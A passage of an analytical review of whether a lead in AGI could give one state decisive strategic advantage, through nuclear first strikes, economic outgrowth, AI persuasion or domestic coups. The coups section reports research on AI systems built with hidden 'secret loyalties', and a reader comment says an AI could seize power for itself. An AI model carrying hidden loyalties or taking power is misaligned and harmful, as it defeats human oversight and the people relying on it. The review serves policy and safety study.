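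#### Missile defence and the warheads that get through

To stop any missiles that survive a first strike, missile defences must detect the launches, track possibly hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them within about 30 minutes. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

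Suppose the rival has 100 warheads, and the first strike and the defences together stop each one with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that none gets through is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Raising the probability for each warhead to 0.999 makes that chance about 90%, and raising it to 0.9999 makes it about 99%. Even 0.99 is extremely demanding. It would take, for example, a first strike that destroys 90% of the warheads and defences that stop 90% of the rest. If the rival doubles its arsenal to 200 warheads and the probability for each stays at 0.99, the chance that none gets through falls from 37% to 13%.

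The calculation unrealistically assumes that each attempt to stop a warhead succeeds or fails independently. Warheads share submarines and interceptors share software, so many attempts would succeed or fail together. For the same average success rate, this makes it more likely that every warhead is stopped, but also that many get through at once. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine would have gained very little.

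Costs also matter. In Pimpale's example, an extra missile costs the rival $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the side building defences loses the contest. It would win if interceptors fell to $100,000 while missiles stayed at $1 million, but that would be a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale predicts only about a tenfold one. A tenfold fall would make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and the rival could regain the advantage with decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors. Pimpale's argument works only if the savings are larger than the article predicts or a first strike leaves few missiles to intercept.

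Even perfect missile defence would not make a country completely safe from nuclear weapons, because they can be delivered in other ways. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently partly because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon sees this as a sign of how states would respond to AGI, and adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. Such responses would strengthen deterrence but also make the world more dangerous.

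#### Command systems

Cyberattacks on a rival's command system might delay retaliation without destroying any weapons. Winter-Levy considers them the most plausible way AI might help an attacker disable such a system, but also the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack early-warning systems outright, but could use vulnerabilities like those Anthropic's Mythos model has discovered to confuse operators or make them doubt what they see. The delay could give the attacker time to find the remaining submarines and trucks.

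Nuclear states have prepared for attacks on their command systems for decades. The American system has more than 150 parts, some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, and critical networks run separately from the internet. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may instruct the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. An attacker also cannot test its malware on the real network, because the rival might take the test for the beginning of a war.

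The defences can also be dangerous. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch. Rendall and colleagues warn that military AI could leave less time for decisions in a crisis and tempt states to delegate launch decisions to machines. AI may therefore make nuclear war more likely even if no state gains the ability to win one.

### How certain would an attacker have to be?

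Fearon's strongest argument against a splendid first strike is that thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation never tested at full scale, and he cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further, arguing that no computer could solve the problem of combining all the necessary sensor data, because a defender can always use decoys to make it harder. Winter-Levy also doubts that AI will end deterrence, but does not go as far as Geist. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's locations for all of China's nuclear weapons, and whether he would stake the country on them.

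An attacker might strike without being certain of destroying every warhead. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, requires only that the attacker avoid "unacceptable damage". Strategists disagree about how much damage is unacceptable. Many academics hold that losing even a few cities would be so terrible that destroying 90% of a rival's arsenal changes little. American policy has long followed damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could give the leading state a meaningful advantage well before a perfect strike became possible. In the example of 100 warheads, a success rate of 0.99 per warhead would let one through on average. Some leaders might accept that if they thought the alternative was permanent subjection.

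Technology could also weaken the moral restraint on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale cites work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on the growing accuracy of missiles, which might allow attackers to destroy silos with much smaller warheads and little fallout. Pimpale estimates that such a strike could kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. This estimate depends on the strike working as planned, since a single surviving submarine could kill millions in the attacker's cities.

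The sceptics have the better case as long as rivals have time to respond, but they are less sure about a very fast intelligence explosion. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt, and Lalwani accepts that a fast enough explosion could change the conclusion. Even then, governments would need time to test the new systems and become confident in them. The main disagreement is about how fast the explosion would be, and nobody has good evidence on that.

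A rival may react long before a leader is ready to strike. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find submerged missile submarines, a state could become less confident that it can retaliate. That state might build more warheads, keep its forces on higher alert, or try to sabotage the leader's AI projects.

### Cyber operations and drones

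A leader might hope to win without attacking its rival's nuclear arsenal. AI could help it break into the networks the rival's army uses to communicate and aim its weapons, while swarms of cheap drones overwhelm the troops. Fearon accepts that one-sided superiority in cyber operations could greatly strengthen conventional attacks, at least for a short time. If both sides had good AI, he expects the opposite effect, because neither could be sure that its own systems were free of enemy software and both would hesitate to start a complicated operation.

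Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt on historical grounds that AI can quickly produce military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. A country with slightly worse software but many more drone factories could have the stronger military.

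New weapons can still decide wars. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow the Russian advance. AI that improved targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he thinks better sensors and firepower would generally favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. He also expects nuclear-armed states to remain dangerous to invade, whatever happens to their conventional forces.

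An attacker might get around nuclear deterrence by taking many small steps, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war to its rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists this as one way around deterrence, alongside a first strike and complete defences. It could work, though the attacker would have to judge its rival's limits correctly every time.

### Deterring, coercing, disarming and governing

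Military dominance includes several powers that a lead in AGI might confer separately, though advocates of racing often speak of dominance as one thing. The power to deter is the easiest to obtain. North Korea has it, although its economy is tiny and the United States has thousands more nuclear warheads. AGI would probably add little to an established nuclear power's ability to deter an invasion.

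Coercion is harder because it means making another state do something it does not want to do. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet can rarely change its behavior on matters it cares about. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, similarly reject the claim that a state needs nuclear superiority to compel its nuclear-armed rivals. These arguments apply only while the weaker side can still retaliate. AGI could lead to wide-ranging coercion if it removed a rival's ability to retaliate, or if the rival's leaders came to believe it had.

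A leader will find it difficult to convince rivals of an advantage that depends on secrecy. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which a state can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew about them. A large stock of interceptors is public and can support a threat. A method of finding submarines is covert, because a rival that learned of it would change how it hides them. A leader with a covert advantage may therefore have to choose between using it and gradually losing it, which makes the advantage more dangerous and less useful for bargaining.

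Disarming a rival would remove the main limit on coercing it, but a winner that wanted to do more than coerce from a distance would still have to govern the population. The American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan are imperfect guides to how hard that would be with AGI, because the United States had to rely on human soldiers, informers and administrators. Tom Davidson and colleagues, whom Fearon cites, warn that a leader might one day control armies of robots and drones. Together with automated surveillance, such forces could greatly reduce the number of soldiers killed in an occupation, though no state has tried this against a large and hostile population.

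The winner may not need to govern other countries. Pimpale counts an actor as having a decisive strategic advantage if it can stop all others from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own, and could plausibly bring itself to do so. A state with this power could leave foreign governments in charge of schools, taxes and policing, and intervene only against AI projects and weapons programmes that threatened its position. It would need far fewer soldiers than an occupier, but it would still have to find and stop every hidden project in countries that might have nuclear weapons. This would be milder for the losers than occupation, but they could not resist if the winner later demanded more.

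## Could a leader dominate through economic growth or political influence?

A country with a lead in AGI might dominate others without attacking them. It could grow until its economy was much larger than all the others combined, make other countries dependent on its technology, or use AI to influence their politics. A small group might also use AI to seize power inside the leading country and take over its lead. None of these routes has to begin with disarming a nuclear rival, but whoever takes one must eventually use money or influence to make others obey.

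### How one country could outgrow all the others

Today a country can build machines much faster than it can raise and train workers, and machines without workers add little. If AI could do the cognitive work and robots the physical work, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth. The country could spend part of its output on chips, power stations and robots. These would produce more output, part of which would pay for more chips and robots.

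A country that produces 25% of world output and grows by 25% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%, would produce 90% of world output after about 17 years. Its output would have to rise from a third of everyone else's combined to nine times as much, a 27-fold increase in the ratio. The ratio would grow by a factor of 1.25/1.03, or about 1.21, each year. If the country's output doubled every year instead, it would reach 90% in about five years.

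This calculation assumes that the rest of the world stays slow. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, reaches a similar result without that assumption. In its simplest version, every country has the same technology, but growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, partly because a larger economy can fund more research. Suppose that initially country A produces 60 and grows at 6% a year, country B produces 40 and grows at 4%, and each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. After 15 years, A produces 600 and B produces 100, so A's share has risen from 60% to 86%.

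The formula would give A infinite output in the seventeenth year, so something has to slow the growth before then. But the argument only works if growth becomes very fast. Forethought thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years, and that at the limits of technology it could double within weeks. The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

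### Trade, missing inputs and copied technology

When countries trade extensively, their economies grow as one, so the largest trading bloc has the advantage of size and grows fastest. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to outgrow the rest of the world alone, and everyone had the same technology, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

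A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can safely cut itself off from the rest. Forethought considers such a share plausible for the country that leads in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. America's 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if its output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 73%, close to the essay's estimate of 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they could try cutting themselves off as a bloc without waiting for such a rise.

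A bloc, unlike a single country, risks splitting after it outgrows its rivals. If 51 of 100 equal economies join to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join. Forethought replies that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government can stop its own economy from splitting up. The second reply is stronger, because allies who share an ideology today may still wonder whether the largest member will need them once the bloc has outgrown its rivals.

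No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips require lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and many other products from different countries. People are also a scarce input until AI can replace them. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, although the United States attracts the most talented ones. Forethought imagines that the United States passes 50% of world output and then suddenly stops trading. If this cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the American share would be unchanged and the United States could still outgrow the rest.

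But the losses may not be equal. If the leader falls from 60 to 20 while the others, who still trade among themselves, fall only from 40 to 20, it loses its majority. A leader whose growth depends on chips might well lose more than its rivals if it could no longer buy the machines to make them. The leader would do better to replace foreign suppliers gradually, which Forethought also thinks is more likely, but that would give them time to notice and raise their prices or refuse to sell.

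Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. The leader has to make discoveries itself, while others can copy them. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power on each question. That graph alone made similar models much easier to build. Foreign developers can also train their models on the answers of any AI sold online, and foreign engineers can take apart any robot they can buy.

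The leader also has a commercial reason to spread its technology. American AI would be most productive when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Workers in a German factory might learn from an American model how to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell such help, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The US government could ban the sales, but the companies would then lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to Chinese competitors.

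Even imperfect copying would greatly delay the leader. If the leader in the first example still grew by 25% a year but copying raised growth elsewhere from 3% to 15%, the leader would need about 40 years to reach 90% of world output. If copying raised growth elsewhere to 20%, the leader would need about 80 years.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying during an intelligence explosion, because once AI systems did all the research, no human employees would know the secrets and rivals could not recruit them as spies. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a strong embargo. Automating research might protect its secrets, but customers could still examine any robots they bought, so the leader would also have to keep its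 best products at home.

Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies currently compete with one another and have no such plan. Forethought thinks the most likely attempt would come from an American-led bloc, which would extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states.

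### When does an economic lead keep growing?

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models the contest between a leading and a following bloc. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and the hardware they have to run it. Imitation closes the gaps, but other forces widen them. Using AI produces experience that improves it, better AI has more uses, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

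In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Wider use improves the AI with strength *β*, and better AI increases use with strength *ρ*. The lead keeps growing if *βρ* is greater than the product of the rates at which the quality and usage gaps would close by themselves. If both gaps would close at 20% a year, that product is 0.04. The lead then grows if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, because *βρ* is 0.09, but the follower catches up if both are 0.1, because *βρ* is 0.01.

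Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values for these strengths and rates. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap was still widening after 20 years, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

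These percentages are shares of simulation runs, not real-world probabilities, and Sytsma does not offer them as forecasts. An intelligence explosion was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, but the choice of inputs made one likely from the start. The number that represents it was drawn uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, and every positive value counts as an explosion, so about five in eight of all runs were set up to have one. The simulations show that a lead can compound, occasionally without an explosion, but nobody has measured the quantities needed to estimate how likely this is.

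Sytsma also simulates what a follower could do once the leader is five times richer. A strong package of restrictions on chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Refusing to sell may therefore be effective against a leader that grows by accumulating hardware, but come too late against one whose AI rapidly improves itself. However, Sytsma does not explicitly model trade in goods. If the followers controlled something the leader could not replace, as ASML does now, refusing to sell it might be more effective than the simulations suggest.

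#### A single company, and the resources of space

Forethought also asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, and considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital, such as machinery and buildings, than everyone else owns, which Forethought puts at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled its capital every month, it would pass that total in just under nine months. If doubling took a year, as Forethought expects soon after AGI, it would need nearly nine years. Competitors could develop equally good AI in that time, and the government could step in. Forethought later added that faster doubling is more plausible if an intelligence explosion comes first.

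A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in outer space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so almost all of it would have to be captured in space. A country that produced 90% of world output for a few years might claim 90% of the solar system's energy, and would keep it even after other countries had copied all its technology. A country with a smaller lead might claim more than its share if the first to arrive could exclude everyone else, but Forethought leaves open whether this is possible.

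### When does wealth become control?

A country that produced 90% of the world's output would not necessarily rule the world. Sytsma does not use "decisive economic advantage" to mean coercive dominance, and leaves open whether the advantage would lead to dominance. North Korea can resist pressure from far richer opponents, but it buys very little from them. A country that ran its economy on the leader's AI would have more to lose by resisting.

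Suppose a country's output is 130 with the leader's models, 120 with the next-best supplier's and 100 with none. If the leader is the only supplier, it can threaten the country with a loss of up to 30. If there is a second supplier, the country can switch and would lose only 10. A government might change a tax or a trade rule to avoid such a loss, but it would probably not give up its independence, even to avoid losing 30.

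Dependence can grow, though, because after ten years the people who once did the work without AI may have retired or forgotten how. If output without any models then fell to 60, the same threat from a sole supplier would be worth 70, and much of the damage would come at once, in hospitals, payment systems and the army. Free models like Alibaba's weaken this leverage because a country can run them on its own computers, but it still has to obtain the chips.

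According to Segal, technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in disputes over taxes or online content moderation. He adds that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to become strong in some part of the AI supply chain, such as chips or data centres, to reduce their dependence on Washington and Beijing. He doubts they can. If advanced models speed up their own improvement, these countries may never catch up.

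A government can use this leverage only if it controls the companies. Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Even the world's strongest military could not assume that its supplier would agree to every use. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, although American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

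CNAS looks at how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. A leader that sells its AI widely gains income and dependent customers, but also helps those customers catch up. Refusing to sell protects its technology but sends customers to its rival. If it sells and then cuts off a customer, it may win that dispute but prompt every other customer to look for a second supplier. The leader can't maximize both its lead and the number of customers who depend on it unless it can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works.

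As the leader grows, buying allies takes a smaller share of its output. Doubling the income of a country that produces 1% of world output through aid would cost the leader 4% of its own output if it produces a quarter of the world total, but only 1.1% if it produces 90%. Allies are most useful early on, before the leader produces half of world output. A leader with 40%, for example, needs partners with just over 10% to form the larger bloc. Amodei's proposal that democracies share the benefits of AI with countries that support them would work similarly.

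An ally that has been paid can still change sides if another power will support it. The leader would control it only after such alternatives had disappeared. Economic growth alone could bring that about, but nuclear-armed rivals would have years to notice, and Forethought deliberately does not address whether they would use force to prevent it. Wealth therefore looks like a plausible way to control small, dependent states, but to control a large nuclear power, the leader would probably have to spend its wealth on the military capabilities it had hoped to do without.

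### Can AI persuade people well enough to control a country?

A leader might try to change what foreigners want instead of forcing them to obey. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good evidence on AI's persuasive ability. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, compared AI models with human persuaders, including experts with cash incentives to win. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

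In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Compared with this group, AI moved opinions by about 13 points, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8. AI also beat professional canvassers by about 6 points. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

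The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to canvassers from a fundraising firm gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more.

AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies, it did no better than coached debaters. Persuasion depended on the number of factual claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as effective as accurate ones.

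A lead in AGI may bring only a small lead in persuasion, because a country with the second-best AI can also produce hundreds of words in a second. A much more capable system might discover better methods of persuasion, but the experiments tested only current models.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on donations in the fourth experiment. If a foreign government's AI held one such conversation with every tenth voter and got the same results, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points some months later. The initial shift could decide a very close vote held just after the conversations, but it would not give the foreign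 government control over the winner.

These results are still several steps away from political control. The participants were paid to have the conversations, while voters can ignore a chatbot. Donating part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller commitment than voting, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test votes. Opponents can use AI too, and governments that control their internet can keep foreign models out. Politicians also answer to parties, courts and armies, and a change in public opinion would not automatically put these under foreign control.

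Repeated exposure is harder to dismiss, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of many conversations add up. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a company that builds the most widely used models could influence debates by deciding which positions the models will argue for. People would come to the company for help with other things, so it would not have to find an audience. A government that controlled such a company could influence politics in every country that relied on it, especially where there was no other supplier.

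### Could a small group seize power at home?

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the state, and these people can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check on power. They consider the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup, and think one could succeed even in an established democracy.

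The danger they describe comes from AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. The head of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to one person, who could then give illegal orders without being refused. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a few officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to gain power until they were ready to act.

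Even if coup plotters have a brilliant AI adviser, human soldiers who hold most of the weapons can still stop them if enough refuse to fire or to guard the new government. The danger of a coup therefore depends on how much of the army and the administration a country has automated, as well as on how capable its AI is. A government that automates its forces quickly to stay ahead of a foreign rival may weaken one of its own defences against a coup.

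*AI-enabled coups* is mainly about power within a country, but secret loyalties could also threaten a foreign government that ran its ministries or weapons on imported AI. If the exporter had hidden instructions in the system, it might be able to give orders where it could previously only threaten to stop deliveries. Unless the buyer found the instructions first, this would come much closer to control than trade or persuasion would.

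A successful coup in the leading country would not give anyone control of the world, because the new rulers would still need a lead over foreign rivals. But they could remove an obstacle to economic dominance. Forethought points out that a group whose AI runs the government and the economy could block the sales through which technology spreads. Citizens would lose the trade and have no vote on the decision.

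Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. These measures would make it harder for one person to control all the AI that matters. But they could also slow a country down or create more opportunities for theft, so a government that believes it is in a race may be reluctant to adopt them.

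A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* notes that coup plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI's goals differed from theirs, it could keep the power for itself.

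## Would a lead be large enough and last long enough?

A country that builds AGI first can dominate its rivals only if they stay far enough behind for long enough. These conditions are separate, because a leader that is a month ahead might have a much larger advantage in capability than another leader that is a year ahead.

### How far ahead would the leader have to be?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a developer would gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) over all its rivals by being first to cross some capability threshold, as advocates of racing often seem to think. Very advanced AI might defeat a rival that has only today's models, yet fail against one that is slightly behind. If AI improved through numbered capability levels, a threshold at level 20 would give a developer who reached it a DSA even over a rival at level 19. In their example, a developer instead needs level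 30 while its competitors are still at level 15, so no single step decides the race.

If a decisive advantage comes from crossing a capability threshold, a lead of one day could be enough. If it depends on the distance between the leader and its rivals, reaching any particular level first gains little, and the leader has to keep widening the gap. The distance view is more convincing for weapons that take years to build, because a rival with nearly equal AI can prepare a defence while the leader is still building. A threshold is more plausible when the first success ends the contest. For example, a slightly better AI might find a flaw in a rival's networks that the rival's own AI had missed, and shut down the rival's data centres before the rival could respond.

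The levels only illustrate the argument, and nobody has a scale that shows how many of them a DSA would require. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore conclude only that a DSA is less likely than advocates of racing suppose, and they lower their estimate of the expected benefit of racing "modestly".

### Theft and copying

A follower could close the gap by stealing the leader's model. Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level would protect a company against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three. Reaching level four or five would probably take much more than a few months of quick fixes.

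*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has spies or other access inside them. Outsiders can't check this claim. Even if it is true, a spy who can read a laboratory's messages may not be able to copy its model weights.

A company can also train its own model on the answers of a rival's model, as American agencies accused several Chinese firms of doing. This technique, called distillation, is easier than stealing weights. It may close only part of the gap with the leader, but the leader can't fully prevent it while selling access to its best model.

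Bostrom writes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if developers shared their algorithms and code freely, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them would then be close to the frontier, and a single dominant developer would be less likely. Secrecy has the opposite effect. Bostrom thinks one company or small group is more likely to keep a crucial algorithm to itself than to acquire most of the world's computing power. He also notes that copying takes time and effort even when an idea is public, so its originator has a short monopoly.

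Complete secrecy would be difficult. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers would reveal a superintelligence project. But a rival that knows the project exists still has to obtain its results. These clues would be more useful for deciding when to spy on or sabotage the project than for catching up with it.

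Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that humans could lose control of AI in an intelligence explosion. That would not shorten the lead, but it would leave no human in charge of the leading system.

Their argument about theft is strongest for a race that ends soon. They acknowledge that AI could help companies find and fix their own security weaknesses, and that nobody knows whether better AI will help attackers or defenders more. A thief also needs the skill to run and improve the stolen model. Otherwise the follower catches up only briefly before the leader pulls ahead again.

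### How large are the gaps now?

Leads in AI have been months long, according to published estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A few months earlier, Epoch had estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models of any kind, compared with about a year in its late 2024 estimate. The leading American laboratories are usually even closer to one another, and they often overtake each other.

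Open models were three months behind on average and Chinese models seven, even though many of the best open models are Chinese. The averages can differ because the open group also included American and European models, such as Meta's Llama, and because each average depends on the period and the models it covers.

The measured size of a lead also depends on the test. A leader that scores 98% and a follower that scores 96% look almost equal, but on a harder test they might score 60% and 30%. Developers can also train their models with well-known tests in mind, and a distilled model may do well on familiar questions and badly on new ones. A follower can therefore be three months behind on one test and a year behind on another.

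Release dates understate the gap between laboratories. A leader may use a model internally for months before releasing it, while a follower that wants attention may release its model as soon as training ends. If the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and the follower finishes and releases an equal one in September, the public gap is three months and the real gap is eight. A DSA depends on the real gap, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to do AI research or look for weaknesses in foreign networks.

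By Segal's figures, the United States had five times as much computing power as China in 2025, yet Chinese models were only months behind, partly because followers can learn from what leaders have already done. The gap in chips could matter more if AI systems took over the research, since chips would then limit how many of them each country could run.

None of these measurements shows whether today's leader could ever dominate anyone, because the same lead in months can represent very different leads in capability.

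### What acceleration would do to a lead

Bostrom's case for a single winner depends on the speed of the takeoff, his term for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, another post from Grace's reading group, outlines his three possibilities. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one may be over in minutes or days. A leader four months ahead would finish a week-long takeoff before anyone else had started, but would go through nearly all of a 20-year takeoff at the same time as its rivals. So the length of the lead matters most in a moderate takeoff.

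Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could outcompete the world, but in Grace's reading group he agreed with Bostrom that very rapid changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% because the ability to do AI research had suddenly become far more valuable than anything else. He thought this unlikely, and without such rapid changes he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

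A moderate acceleration could still turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make its research five times as fast. Over the next four months, the leader makes 20 months of progress, measured at the old speed, while the follower makes four. The lead grows from four months to 20. If the follower stayed at the old speed, the lead would grow by another 16 months every four months.

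But the follower has now reached the point where the leader began to accelerate. If its research also becomes five times as fast, the gap stops growing. The leader is still 20 months ahead at the old pace, but the follower can cover that distance in four months, so the lead in calendar time has not changed.

A four-month lead may be too short to exploit. Even if AI cut a ten-year weapons programme to one year, the follower would have equally good AI for the last eight months and could use it to prepare a defence. To benefit from a short lead, the leader would need either something faster than developing a new weapon, such as a cyberattack, or a way to stop the follower from accelerating.

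If a follower stole the leader's model, the most plausible way for the lead to keep growing is that the follower would be short of chips. With a fifth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a fifth as many AI researchers. Its research would not necessarily be five times slower, because extra researchers often duplicate one another's work, but it might never reach the leader's speed. This depends on the leader keeping its advantage in chips.

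#### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2019 that a DSA was possible even if AI developed gradually in many places. He assumed a "soft takeoff", which would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. During and after the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. A lead of three years would therefore be enough if progress were 10 times faster, and about four months if it were 100 times faster. The average Chinese lag of seven months falls within that range.

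Britain could not keep its early industrial technology secret, so it did not conquer the world with it. Spies and entrepreneurs took designs abroad despite laws against exporting them. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would find secrecy easier, because it has far fewer people than a national economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. It could also earn money without revealing its methods, as Google sells access to its search engine without publishing how it works. Or a government could tax a booming economy and use the money to fund a secret project.

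In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two developers to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Similarly, if both developers keep all their discoveries secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same.

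Developers also learn from public research, which Kokotajlo compares to a strong wind that pushes both cars. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and the follower learns 100 ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If public research then makes progress ten times as fast, the follower learns 1,000 ideas a year and can catch up in about five weeks. The leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead. Grace made a related point about the period before AI contributes most of its own improvement. If most progress still comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast as the leader.

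Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. A DSA becomes less likely the more widely AI progress is distributed, but he still thought one was possible if progress was concentrated. He expected that it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

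One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model was a bit "janky". If the reader is right, the analogy of the identical cars is less reassuring, because the distance between them grows. The follower at level 15 could be only four months behind the leader at level 30 and still be defenceless against it for those four months. Whether the leader can dominate then depends on how much it can do in that time.

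Another reader suggested that spying depends on people and institutions and might not speed up as much as research. If the leader discovered ideas ten times as fast while spies stole them at the old rate, the leader could keep many more secret. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of public research. He thought a decisive strategic advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

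A leader also has to stay ahead. Mateusz notes that the longer it takes to develop AI that could bring a DSA, the more that chance and unforeseen events will influence who gets it first. A country that is six months ahead at the start of a ten-year race is much less likely to get there first than one that is six months ahead when its AI starts to automate research.

### The American nuclear monopoly

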